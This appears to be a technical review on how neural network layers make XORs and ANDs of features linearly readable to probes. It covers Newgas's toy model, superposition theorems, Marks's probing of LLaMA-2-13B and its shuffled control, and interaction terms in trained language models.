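The table shows each neuron class's output when no other input is active, using Newgas's illustrative bias of 0.05. For instance, a B1 neuron outputs ReLU(0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05) = 0 when both inputs are true. The last two columns combine these outputs into AND and XOR.

| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) |
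|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both combinations give the correct value in every row. For AND, the first row gives 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. In the second row, A and B2 are both 0.15 and cancel, as do A and B1 in the third. In the last row only A is nonzero, which gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. For XOR, the first row gives 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0, the two middle rows each give (20/3) × 0.15 = 1, and the last row gives 0 because B1, B2 and C are all zero.

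The second differences show where the interaction comes from. They are 0 for class A and −0.1 for B1 and B2, as the formula for a single neuron predicts, since the smaller of 0.1 and 0.25 is 0.1. For class C the second difference is 0.05, entirely because of the bias. The AND readout combines these with signs that make every nonzero term positive, giving 4 × (0 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 1, which is the second difference of AND.

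The four columns are linearly independent, so any Boolean function of v₁ and v₂ is a linear combination of them. The neurons are the same for all of these functions, and only the readout weights change. Newgas's answer to the puzzle in Marks's post is that when a model learns to compute some other Boolean operation on two features, the same neurons also make their XOR readable.

### The XOR needs larger weights

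Newgas also gives a combination meant to recover the basic feature v₁ from the neurons, 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C. On his table, it gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the four rows, which is v₂. Swapping the coefficients of B1 and B2 corrects this, since 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C gives 0, 0, 1 and 1. The error does not affect his comparison between v₁ and the XOR, because both versions use the same four coefficients and B1 and B2 have equal shares of the neurons.

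That comparison concerns the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If each class is treated as a single neuron, the norm is 6.8 for v₁ and 16.3 for XOR, 2.4 times as large. But the classes differ in size. A readout that gives a class of N neurons a total weight of W has the smallest norm when each neuron gets W/N, which adds W²/N to the squared norm. For the same total weight, a smaller class therefore adds more to the norm. The table lists the norms calculated both ways, using p = 0.75 and 1,000 neurons for the calculation that accounts for class size.

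| Readout | A | B1 | B2 | C | Norm by class | Norm over 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| AND | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| XOR | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | 16.3 | 1.82 |

Over the neurons, the readout for XOR needs a norm about 3.5 times as large as the readout for v₁. Class C has only 62 neurons, but it gets the largest weight and accounts for 86% of the XOR readout's squared norm.

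If the readout can also add a constant, as most probes can, both norms shrink and their ratio falls to about 2.6. Newgas notes that penalising the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares may reverse the preference for v₁ for some values of p. The preference doesn't reverse with the numbers in the table, since the absolute sizes add up to 13.3 for v₁ and 26.7 for XOR. Newgas expects the usual penalties to push a probe towards v₁ when both directions would fit its training data.

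### How averaging removes the noise

The calculation so far has ignored the other inputs. In the actual task, exactly three inputs are true at a time, so one other input is true when v₁ and v₂ both are, two when only one of them is, and three when neither is. Each of these other inputs adds 0.1 or −0.25 to a neuron's sum, the same amounts that v₁ and v₂ add.

With Newgas's illustrative numbers, a neuron with positive weights for all three active inputs has a sum of 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35. If one of those weights is negative, the sum is 0.05 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0, and if more than one is, the sum is below zero. So each neuron outputs 0.35 if all three weights are positive and 0 otherwise. Each weight is positive with probability 0.75, which gives the following average outputs for the classes.

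| True inputs among v₁ and v₂ | Other active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 3 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| only v₂ | 2 | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 | 0 |
| only v₁ | 2 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0.263 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers have changed, but the zeros and the equal values are in the same places. A + C − B1 − B2 is still zero in the first three rows, and B1 + B2 − 2C is still zero in the first and last. So, on average, the readouts still work with the other inputs present. They only need different multipliers, about 3.8 instead of 4 for AND and about 5.1 instead of 6.7 for XOR.

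The other inputs add scatter, because each neuron outputs either 0.35 or 0 depending on which of them are active. In the cases where a neuron can fire, its output has a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.17 around its class average. Averaging N neurons makes the standard deviation √N times smaller, as long as their weights are independent. For the 562 neurons in class A, it falls to about 0.006. When both inputs are true, only class A is active, and the AND readout gives 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

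The scatter is largest when neither input is true, because all four classes are then active, including the small class C. Both readouts then average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for AND and 0.24 for XOR. A threshold of 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations away for AND but about two for XOR, so it misreads the XOR in about 2% of these cases. When at least one input is true, it makes practically no errors. Four times as many neurons would halve the scatter.

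An error rate of 2% would give a network about ninety wrong answers on every input if it needed all 4,950 XORs at once. But a probing experiment tests one XOR at a time, usually on data where the four combinations of the two features are equally common, and the probe would then be right about 99.5% of the time. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) makes the general point that a layer can have a tiny average error per output and still fail on most inputs, so it matters whether a paper reports the average error or the share of inputs that fail. The nearly perfect probe scores that Marks reported could therefore come from neurons that represent XORs too noisily for a network to rely on many of them at once.

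### Why the network learned a dense circuit

Newgas argues that the dense circuit has smaller errors than the sparse one when few inputs are active. In the sparse circuit, each input weight is 1 with probability log²m/√d and 0 otherwise, where m is the number of inputs and d the number of neurons. The readout for a pair averages the neurons connected to both inputs. With s active inputs, he estimates that the variance of a readout is proportional to s/(√d·log²m) in the sparse circuit and s²/d in the dense one.

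A sparse neuron is less noisy because most active inputs don't affect it, but few sparse neurons connect to both inputs in a pair. Every active input affects a dense neuron, but the readout can average over all the dense neurons. The dense case has an extra factor of s because the outputs of the four classes become more alike as more inputs are active, so the readout needs larger weights. Ignoring constants, the dense circuit is better if s is below √d/log²m.

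These estimates apply to very large layers, so we can't infer much from them about the network that Newgas trained. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sparse recipe would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs (using natural logarithms), so it wouldn't be sparse. The crossover would be at 1.5 active inputs, but the network had three. Newgas also says that his analysis relies on approximations he has not proved, such as treating the ReLU as if it multiplied the variance by a constant.

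His other explanation, weight decay, is more convincing at this scale. Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so a readout that spreads a given total weight over many neurons is penalized less than one that concentrates it on a few. That would also explain why the network didn't switch to one neuron per pair when it had enough neurons.

When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the network often learned something worse than this circuit, particularly if it had no more neurons than inputs. In some runs the first layer's weights barely changed from their random starting values. In others the output was 0.4·(v₁ + v₂). These networks had learned an additive approximation with no interaction term, since 0.4 is the best coefficient for v₁ + v₂ when the three cases count equally.

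Not all small networks learn dense circuits. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that was trained to apply a ReLU to each of many continuous inputs and learned something close to the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that what small trained networks learn depends on their architecture and loss function. For reading XORs, the density of the circuit matters less than whether its neurons respond to the same two features in enough different ways.

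### Random weights work too

In one variation, Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The pattern of readout weights was similar, and the loss was higher by only a constant factor. He concludes that the two-valued weights are not essential and doubts they would appear outside toy models.

Hänni and colleagues had already proved a version of this for layers that are wide enough. If a layer has no biases and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, a readout can recover the AND of two inputs by giving a positive weight to neurons where the two input weights have the same sign and a negative weight to the rest. This is the combination A + C − B1 − B2 again. It works because the sum of two weights varies more when they have the same sign than when they have opposite signs, and after the ReLU a larger spread means a larger average output.

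The frozen layer is closer to the puzzle about language models than the trained one is. Training rewarded the trained network for computing the AND of every pair of inputs, which explains its interaction terms even though XOR wasn't the goal. Nobody has suggested that language models are rewarded for combining "Alice is speaking" with "the sentence contains 'not'". The frozen layer wasn't rewarded for combining anything, yet its neurons still made the ANDs readable. Because XOR and AND depend on the same interaction term, this makes the XORs readable too.

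Neuroscientists had made the same argument about brains. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues studied prefrontal cortex neurons that respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. They argued that non-linear mixtures greatly increase the number of functions a simple readout can compute.

Newgas lists further simplifications in his model. Each input and output stands for exactly one feature, unlike in a language model. He did not systematically map which levels of sparsity produce the circuit, and he does not know why training settles on these particular values of u, l and p. Averaging works so well partly because his inputs are independent of one another, apart from the rule that exactly three are true. In real text, features occur together. A sentence about a city is usually also about a country, and a negated sentence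 tends to contain other words typical of negation. If the same few features are always active alongside a and b, they shift the neurons in the same way each time, and adding more neurons does not average that shift away.

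## How many conjunctions can one layer make readable at once?

The untrained layer in Newgas's experiment made the AND of every pair of inputs readable, but it had only 100 inputs, so the result might be peculiar to small networks. Several theorems describe what happens as the number of inputs grows. They are about conjunctions (ANDs), but they carry over to XORs because a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b). If a readout gives the AND to within ε, and a and b are still available alongside it, the XOR is readable to within 2ε.

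### The universal AND problem

Hänni and colleagues posed the universal AND problem, in which a layer of d ReLU neurons receives m binary inputs, at most s of which are 1 at the same time. For each of the m(m−1)/2 pairs of inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs must be within ε of 1 when both inputs are 1 and within ε of 0 otherwise. The aim is to make d as small as possible. Each pair has its own readout weights, which don't count towards d.

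The obvious solution is to use one neuron per pair of inputs, computing ReLU(a + b − 1). It is exact no matter how many inputs are true, but it needs 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. Nearly all of these neurons output zero at any moment, which makes a solution with fewer neurons possible. For example, if three inputs are true, only three neurons have a non-zero output.

### Averaging over random subsets

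In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs, with each input included with probability p and given weight 1. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs one less than the number of true inputs in its subset, or 0 if there are none. A neuron therefore fires when at least two inputs in its subset are true, but its output doesn't show which ones. To read a AND b, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both a and b.

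Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and d = 10,000 neurons, each neuron receives any given input with probability p = 0.1, and exactly three inputs are true. About p²·d = 100 neurons receive both a and b.

- If a and b are both true, each of these neurons outputs 1, or 2 if it also watches the third true input. The average is about 1.1.
- If only a is true, each outputs the number of other true inputs it watches. There are two of these, so the average is about 0.2.
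- If neither is true, a neuron fires only if it watches at least two of the three true inputs. The average is about 0.03.

When averaged over 100 neurons, the 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a threshold of 0.7 separates true from false by a wide margin. The layer has about one neuron for every fifty pairs.

The theorem uses p = log²m/√d, which fixes how many neurons watch the same inputs.

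| Neurons that watch | Expected number |
|---|---|
| one given input | √d·log²m |
| two given inputs | log⁴m |
| three given inputs | log⁶m/√d |
| four given inputs | log⁸m/d |

With this p, the number of neurons connected to both inputs in a given pair doesn't depend on d, and it is large enough that every pair has some. The number of these neurons also connected to a third or fourth input shrinks as d grows.

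The readout is never too low, because the neurons it averages all output at least 1 when both inputs are true, and no neuron's output is negative. So the proof only has to limit how far the readout can be too high. If a or b is true, a neuron in the average adds an error only if it is also connected to another true input. Any one such input is connected to a fraction of about log²m/√d of the neurons in the average. There are at most s such inputs, and a neuron's excess output is at most about s, so the error is at most of the order s²·log²m/√d. If neither a nor b is true, a neuron adds an error only if it is connected to two other true inputs, and the error is at most of the order s³·log⁴m/d.

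Both errors shrink as d grows. For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues conclude that about log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough. When m is large enough, the layer can therefore have far fewer neurons than inputs, let alone pairs of inputs.

But m has to be very large for this construction to save neurons. If the unstated constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives about 500 million neurons for 1,000 inputs, a thousand times more than one neuron per pair. The two counts are equal at roughly 400,000 inputs. The formula includes powers of the logarithm so that the probability of the construction failing shrinks faster than any power of m. The example with p = 0.1 needed far fewer neurons because it only had to keep true and false on opposite sides of a threshold.

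The same method works for larger conjunctions. With a bias of 1 − n and a higher connection probability, each neuron activates when at least n of its inputs are true, instead of at least two. Every Boolean function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of ANDs, the inputs themselves and a constant, so a wide enough layer makes all such functions readable, including the XOR of three or four features.

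### Random weights and the universal XOR experiment

Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random layers requires about 1/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. The readout for the conjunction of a and b adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If a is false, its weight has no effect on a neuron's output, so the output is as likely to be added as subtracted, and the readout averages zero. The same holds if b is false.

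The theorem treats s as a constant, but in practice the readout gets less accurate as s grows, because with more true inputs the neurons' outputs are larger and any one pair changes them less. A rough calculation gives this readout a typical error of about 2.8·s/√d, which grows with s at the same rate as Newgas's estimate for dense circuits. With 10,000 neurons, the error is about 0.25 when ten inputs are true and nearly 3 when a hundred are, at which point the readout gives almost no information about the AND.

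The theorem grew out of a small experiment, which Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob described in an online discussion. They trained a narrow network with one layer of neurons on the universal AND task and on a matching universal XOR task, in which the readouts must give the XOR of every pair. Then they reset the first layer to random values, froze it, and trained only the readouts. The errors were about as small as when they trained the whole network.

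These errors have to be compared with those of a weighted sum of the inputs without any neurons, which has an error of 1/4 for AND and 1/2 for XOR. The three researchers plotted a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, and all but the largest errors were below 1/4. XOR is the cleaner test because the inputs don't help at all without neurons. The researchers still considered their evidence weak because they had no principled way to decide how small an error should count as success.

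Hänni and colleagues suggest that the theorem could explain why Marks was able to read XORs of unrelated features. They also caution that a successful linear probe is not strong evidence that the model uses what the probe finds, because a probe can find combinations in a random layer that no later layer uses.

### When the inputs are in superposition too

So far each input has had its own entry, but a language model's features are in superposition, so the neurons also have to deal with interference. Hänni and colleagues give three different answers for how many neurons this takes. Their abstract gives about m^(2/3), one theorem gives about √m, and a corollary allows m to be any fixed power of d, which would make the required d smaller still.

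A rough calculation supports the m^(2/3) figure for the sparse construction. A neuron that reads a subset of the features needs the sum of their probes as its weights. Ignoring logarithms, p is 1/√d, so the subset has m/√d features. Each of their probes overlaps with the vectors of the features that are true by about 1/√d, with a random sign. The m/√d overlaps add up to an error of about √(m/d^1.5), which is small only if d is larger than m^(2/3).

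If d were only √m, the same error would be about d^(1/4), which is 10 for a layer of 10,000 neurons, compared with a signal of 1. In the main text, the proof of the √m theorem includes only a remark that careful tracking of the errors gives √m. The appendix derives √m in one sentence from a more general result about computing a chosen list of ANDs. The paper does not reconcile √m with m^(2/3), and m^(2/3) is the safer figure for this construction.

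The corollary is about a layer with random normal weights, which can handle many more features. A sparse neuron is meant to ignore most features, so anything it picks up from them by accident is error. A random neuron has no features to ignore, because the readout adapts to whatever weights the neuron has. Features that are false then add nothing to the neuron's sum, so the error depends on how many features are true and hardly at all on how many exist.

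The limit of m^(2/3) returns when layers are stacked. The readout errors of one layer become the input errors of the next, and after many layers they would swamp the signal. Hänni and colleagues insert error-correcting layers, which copy each feature to many random neurons, round each neuron's value to the nearest whole number, and read the feature back by averaging. This works as long as m is at most about d^1.5, the same condition as before. With an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, a network about m^(2/3) neurons wide can compute a Boolean circuit with m gates per layer at almost any depth, provided that few gates are true at a time.

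Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found that changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, barely affect its output until they exceed a certain size. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence that real models correct errors.

For ANDs alone, a readout with a threshold may not need any neurons to combine the inputs. *The Ball and the Box* considers a vector that stores features along random directions, and gives formulas for how many dimensions it needs so that a separate threshold for each pair gets every AND right on a typical input. If ten features out of a million are true, the formulas give about 2,200 dimensions when every threshold is 1.5, and about 1,400 when the threshold is chosen optimally. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large numbers, but the 5,120 entries of an activation in LLaMA-2-13B would be more than enough. No number of dimensions would be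 enough for the XORs, because the stored vector is a plain sum of feature vectors. A probe that can read a great many XORs is therefore strong evidence that neurons combine the inputs, while one that can read a great many ANDs is only weak evidence.

### Storing features and computing with them

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limits on what one layer can compute. They study a different task, in which someone chooses an ordered list of m′ pairs of inputs and the network has to output the ANDs of those pairs in that order.

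Their lower bound comes from counting. A network whose weights take up B bits can compute at most 2^B different functions, because there are only that many ways to set the weights. Each ordered list of input pairs to AND defines a different function, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists. For 1,000 ANDs of 1,000 inputs, this is about 18,900 bits. With eight bits per weight, the network needs at least about 2,400 weights, or roughly a 49-by-49 matrix.

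In general, the weights need on the order of m′·log m′ bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the weights form square matrices, the network needs on the order of √(m′·log m′) neurons per layer. Adler and Shavit prove that this still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of its inputs, as long as the share is below one half. The bound doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected.

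Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach the limit. With about √m′·log m′ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, their network computes all m′ ANDs without errors, even when the inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Hänni and colleagues assign a random set of neurons to each input and use the overlap between two inputs' sets to compute their AND, for every pair of inputs, whereas Adler and Shavit assign a random set to each output and connect both of its inputs to every neuron in that set.

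This avoids using neurons on pairs that don't need to be computed. It works badly for an input that belongs to many pairs, because that input would be connected to a large share of the neurons. For inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) outputs, the construction therefore goes back to giving each input its own set of neurons. With v true inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor of about v·2^v·log m, which is more than 10,000 when v is ten.

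According to the two bounds, the number of features that n neurons can store grows exponentially with n if only a few are true at a time, but the number of outputs they can compute grows no faster than n²/log n. Ignoring constants, that limit is two to three million outputs for 5,120 neurons.

This is compatible with the theorem about random layers, in which d neurons make m²/2 ANDs readable even if m is a large power of d. In the universal AND problem, the layer computes the same thing whichever ANDs one wants to read, and the pair is selected by the readout weights, which the problem doesn't count. Adler and Shavit require the network to produce the chosen outputs itself, so its own weights have to encode the choice.

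A researcher trains a probe's readout outside the model, so the XORs that probes can read from a layer may far outnumber the combinations that the model could compute and pass on.

### Do trained networks use these schemes?

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for the output-based scheme in small networks, most of them with a single hidden layer. They trained the networks by gradient descent on Boolean formulas, such as an OR of several ANDs, and examined the signs of the weights. If a network gives each AND its own set of neurons, both inputs of that AND should have positive weights on the same neurons. They found this pattern much more often than expected by chance, and in the simplest networks they could recover the formula from the weights.

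They also tested longer formulas. Past some length, the sets of neurons no longer fit into the layer without overlapping too much, and the network's accuracy breaks down. The networks did not seem to have another method to use instead. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find such a scheme when the task consists of particular ANDs, but it doesn't show whether a network also makes combinations readable that its task never required.

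In a separate line of work, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, few of which were non-zero at a time. The network did better than the simplest strategy, which is to handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the other 50, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues (2025) argued that this was probably not computation in superposition.

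According to *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, which shares an author with that critique, Bhagat and colleagues traced the improvement to a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons to the output. This connection mixed a little of the other inputs into each target value, and the network benefited from the mixing. Without it, a network trained on the usual squared error learned the simple strategy and ignored half its inputs.

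In the newer experiment, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim left the connection out and trained on the fourth power of the error, which weights a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. The network then handled all 100 inputs about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the simple strategy's. Each input activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron was activated by ten to twelve inputs. Every other exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a similar solution.

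So the same 50 neurons can process each input jointly or split the inputs up, depending on how heavily the loss penalizes large errors. Language models are trained on a different loss, cross-entropy on the next token, and these experiments don't show which outcome it favors. The task also didn't require combining inputs, since each output depends on only one. In Newgas's experiment, which did require combinations, every neuron responded to every input instead of to a sparse subset.

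### What the theorems assume

The theorems about random and designed layers assume that features are either true or false, that only a few are true at a time, and that the layer is very wide. Hänni and colleagues list the first two among their limitations and consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse. If hundreds of features are true at every token, the errors calculated above for a random layer would hide most ANDs, and therefore most XORs. The proofs also rely on random weights being independent, but training makes weights depend on one another and on the data.

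The universal AND problem also requires a small error for every pair of inputs and every allowed combination of the others, whereas a probing experiment tests one XOR at a time. Marks's probes could therefore succeed on a layer that falls far short of the theorems' requirements. Their success doesn't show that the layer makes the XORs of arbitrary features readable, even if sufficiently wide random layers do.

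## Does incidental computation explain the XORs in trained models?

If any sufficiently wide random layer makes ANDs and XORs readable, the XORs in a language model might be a by-product of its size. This is the simplest incidental explanation, and if it is right, an untrained model should have the same XORs. Readers of Marks's post proposed several other incidental explanations, which depend on something that trained models do and random ones don't.

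### Shuffling the weights

To test whether chance alone could explain the XORs, Marks made a "reset" copy of LLaMA-2-13B by permuting the numbers in every weight matrix along its last dimension. Drawing new weights at random would also have erased what the model had learned, but he thought permuting was more principled because it keeps basic statistics such as the typical size of the weights. He then repeated the Alice and Bob experiment on the copy.

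In the scrambled model, probes could still detect has_alice and has_not, because the model gives the word "Alice" the same vector every time and its attention still carries some mixture of the earlier vectors to the final full stop. Probes could not detect whether a statement was true, which suggests that no simple rule based on single words determines truth in this dataset. On has_alice XOR has_not, the probe did not beat the 75% accuracy that an OR probe reaches. Marks concluded that chance did not explain the XORs in trained models.

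The control had the same flaw that had pushed some scores below 50%. Accidental patterns in Marks's training set tended to reverse in his test set, and a probe that finds no real signal learns little except those patterns.

The flaw probably also lowered the shuffled model's score on has_alice XOR has_not, which mattered most. A statement and its negation have opposite labels for this XOR, so a probe that has partly memorised one tends to get the other wrong. With an 80/20 split, a test statement's partner is in the training set four times out of five. The trained model's signal was strong enough to overcome this bias, but the bias could have hidden a weak signal in the shuffled model.

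One reader suggested drawing the training and test sets with replacement from the full dataset, which would make them independent but let them overlap somewhat. Marks instead relied on his rerun with 10,000 inputs, each of which began with its own generated passage, so the two sets no longer had to balance each other. If he kept the 80/20 split, the probe also had more training examples (8,000) than weights. The rerun fixed the scores but did not repeat the control in a useful form. Marks said that probes did badly on has_true, apparently in the shuffled model, because "true" or "false" came one token before the position where he took the activation. If a probe can barely detect has_true, its failure on has_true XOR has_banana is no evidence about whether random layers combine features.

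### Is a shuffled model a fair stand-in?

One commenter agreed that the model with scrambled weights fails, but argued that the XORs in trained models could still be incidental. Training rewards a model for representations that let later layers solve many different prediction tasks with few further non-linear steps. Such a representation would make many Boolean functions readable, even if none of them was a goal in itself. A model with scrambled weights has no such representations, so under this explanation it should fail.

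*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) provides some independent evidence that the activations of trained and untrained models differ in the relevant way. It measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies locally. In trained models, intrinsic dimension rises to a peak and then falls in later layers. The peak is much lower when the input is random text, and untrained models have no peak. A shuffled model may therefore have fewer independent directions from which a probe could construct an XOR, though the paper did not examine XORs.

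A transformer can still combine its inputs when its internal layers have random weights. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* trained only the embedding layers, which convert tokens to and from vectors, and left everything between them at random values. The models learned modular arithmetic, decimal addition and other tasks that require combining several tokens. Training could fit the input vectors to the random layers, but Marks's control scrambled the embeddings too, so nothing matched the inputs to the layers.

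### Copies of the same feature

Fabien Roger, who distrusted the scores below 50%, ran a quick experiment. He generated vectors whose entries were +1 or −1 and passed them through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. When every entry of the input vector was a separate feature, probes could not read the XORs. Probes could read them when he built the vectors by repeating a much shorter vector many times, so that each feature appeared in many entries.

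A counting argument explains the difference. Suppose we use weighted sums of an activation's d entries to predict many quantities that are uncorrelated with one another. The shares of variance explained, one for each quantity, can add up to at most d, because a d-dimensional space has at most d uncorrelated directions. With 1,000 independent features, there are 499,500 pairwise XORs, all uncorrelated. Even if a 1,000-entry activation encoded only these XORs, weighted sums could explain just 0.2% of the variance of an average XOR. If the 1,000 entries are instead 50 copies of 20 features, there are only 190 pairwise XORs, well below the limit of 1,000.

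Copying means that fewer distinct features share the network, so it amounts to giving a few features a very wide network. A neuron with random weights on 50 copies of a feature in effect has one random weight on that feature. Since every feature gets the same number of copies, none becomes stronger relative to the others. Roger thought that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough for this to explain the XORs.

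Incidental computation may explain the XORs found in probing experiments if the inputs vary in only a few ways. In Marks's statements, little varies except the speaker, the word "not", the city and the country, so they resemble Roger's experiment with 20 features more than his experiment with 1,000. This would also help explain why the XOR was hard to read in the more varied Amazon reviews. No one has tested this by making the texts more or less varied while keeping the model and the two features fixed.

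### Why a random layer can work in a proof and fail in LLaMA

Several differences between the random layers in the theorem and the shuffled LLaMA together probably explain why the theorem's result does not hold in the shuffled model. This is an inference, since nobody has changed the differences one at a time.

The most important difference is how strongly the two features reach the neurons. Take a ReLU neuron without bias whose weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1 across inputs, and suppose that a and b each shift this sum by w up or down. The neuron is active on about half of inputs, so a shifts its output by w/2 on average. The two features interact only when the sum is near zero, where the ReLU bends. If the sum is normally distributed, the size of this interaction is about 0.4·w², where 0.4 is the density at zero. As w shrinks, the signal for a single feature therefore shrinks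 in proportion to w, and the signal for the XOR in proportion to w².

If the noise in different neurons is independent and w is 0.3, a probe needs roughly 80 such neurons to read a with 99% accuracy and about 1,400 to read the XOR. If w is 0.1, it needs about 740 for a and more than 100,000 for the XOR. A trained probe can do better by cancelling noise that neurons share, but the gap between the two counts is large. In a shuffled model, the speaker's name is one of about a dozen tokens that scrambled attention mixes together at the full stop. Its signal there may well be strong enough for a probe to read the name, but far too weak for a probe to read the name's XOR with anything else.

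The random layers that succeed have much easier conditions than LLaMA-2-13B. Newgas used ten neurons per input, with three inputs active at a time and each input in its own entry. In the theorem, the layer can be as wide as the chosen error requires, while LLaMA-2-13B has a fixed width and its neurons must write their results back into 5,120 shared entries.

The theorem also shows only that suitable readout weights exist. Marks's probe was trained on fewer examples than it had weights, so many different settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. The usual training penalties favour small weights, which rely on the directions along which activations vary most. An XOR direction with a tiny margin between its true and false cases contributes almost nothing to such a solution. The probe can then fail on new statements even though other weights would have read the XOR correctly.

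### Features that interfere with each other

A commenter called Hoagy proposed that the model computes feature a slightly differently depending on whether feature b is present, rather than computing their XOR. Any such systematic difference is an interaction term between a and b.

Attention can produce an XOR. An attention head at the full stop collects information from earlier tokens, weighting them with a softmax. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so giving weight to "not" leaves less for the other tokens. Suppose one head gives the speaker's name a weight of 0.2 in sentences without "not" and 1/6 in sentences with it, while a second head ignores "not" and always gives the name 0.2. Let s be +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and let each head write the speaker along its own direction, with strengths y₁ and y₂.

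| Sentence | y₁ | y₂ | 55·y₂ − 60·y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| without "not" | s/5 | s/5 | −s |
| with "not" | s/6 | s/5 | +s |

The last column is the XOR in the ±1 coding, with its sign reversed. With only the first head, the four cases would form a trapezoid, with the speaker on one axis and "not" on the other, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a trapezoid from the other. The second head makes the separation possible because it writes the speaker along a different direction and responds differently to "not".

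This XOR is so faint that a probe needs weights of 55 and 60 to read it, whereas it can read the speaker with a weight of 5 on y₂ alone. If the rest of the text adds noise of 0.01 to each of y₁ and y₂, the speaker reading moves by about 0.05 and the XOR reading by about 0.8, nearly as much as the signal of 1. For this reason, Hoagy predicted that the true and false cases of an XOR would lie close to the boundary between them. The XOR's low salience in Marks's plots fits this prediction, but it would fit most incidental explanations, so it is weak evidence for interference in particular.

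Hoagy expected neurons to behave similarly, because a neuron can respond less to a when b has already pushed it towards its limit. He suggested training a small model on a task that gives it no reason to learn XORs, or setting the weights by hand, and then probing for XORs.

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to the first experiment, though it was designed to study how models represent words. The researchers invented languages with 60 word forms and four grammatical classes, and trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the next token. In some of these languages, the word, its class and the surrounding context each contributed separately to the prediction, and nothing depended on a particular word appearing in a particular class. The researchers then split the hidden activations into a part for the word, a part for the class and an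 interaction term.

Networks with a linear hidden layer cannot form an interaction from such data. ReLU networks can, even though their task does not require one. The interaction was measurably different from zero in 45% of ReLU runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and too faint to detect in the rest. In the widest networks, its median size was 0.56% of the word-and-class structure.

### Interactions in trained language models

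Houghton and colleagues also measured the interaction in six trained language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used words such as "walk" that occur as both nouns and verbs, and nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. At layer 0, before any computation on the context, the interaction made up less than 1% of the word-and-class structure in every model. It rose with depth to between 4.6% and 24.5%.

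This is expected if each layer's non-linear steps add to the interaction, and it fits the commenter's prediction that XOR probes should do worse in earlier layers than in layer 14, which Marks used. It also resembles Hoagy's account. After removing the general noun-verb direction, a probe for a single word could still tell its noun uses from its verb uses with 90% to 94% accuracy in the two largest models. The models therefore represent "verb" partly in a way specific to each word.

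But combining a word with its class can help a language model predict text, since "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb have different meanings and continuations. The interaction was also many times larger in the language models than in the networks with purely additive data. Much of the interaction may therefore be useful, but the measurement cannot separate the useful part from the accidental part.

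*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a contrasting result. It measured the share of variation in activations that comes from the interaction between the task a transformer is performing and the current token, and treated that share as small enough for an additive model to be accurate. The two findings are compatible, because a probe can read an XOR that accounts for little of the variation if little else varies along its direction.

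The best evidence that models represent combinations they don't use comes from an experiment that also tested whether the model relied on them. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that require adding the time between two months, A and B, to a third month, C. For example, the time between January and March is the same as the time between May and July. They ran the model on all combinations of months and split the activation at the last token into a part for each month, a part for each pair and a part for all three together.

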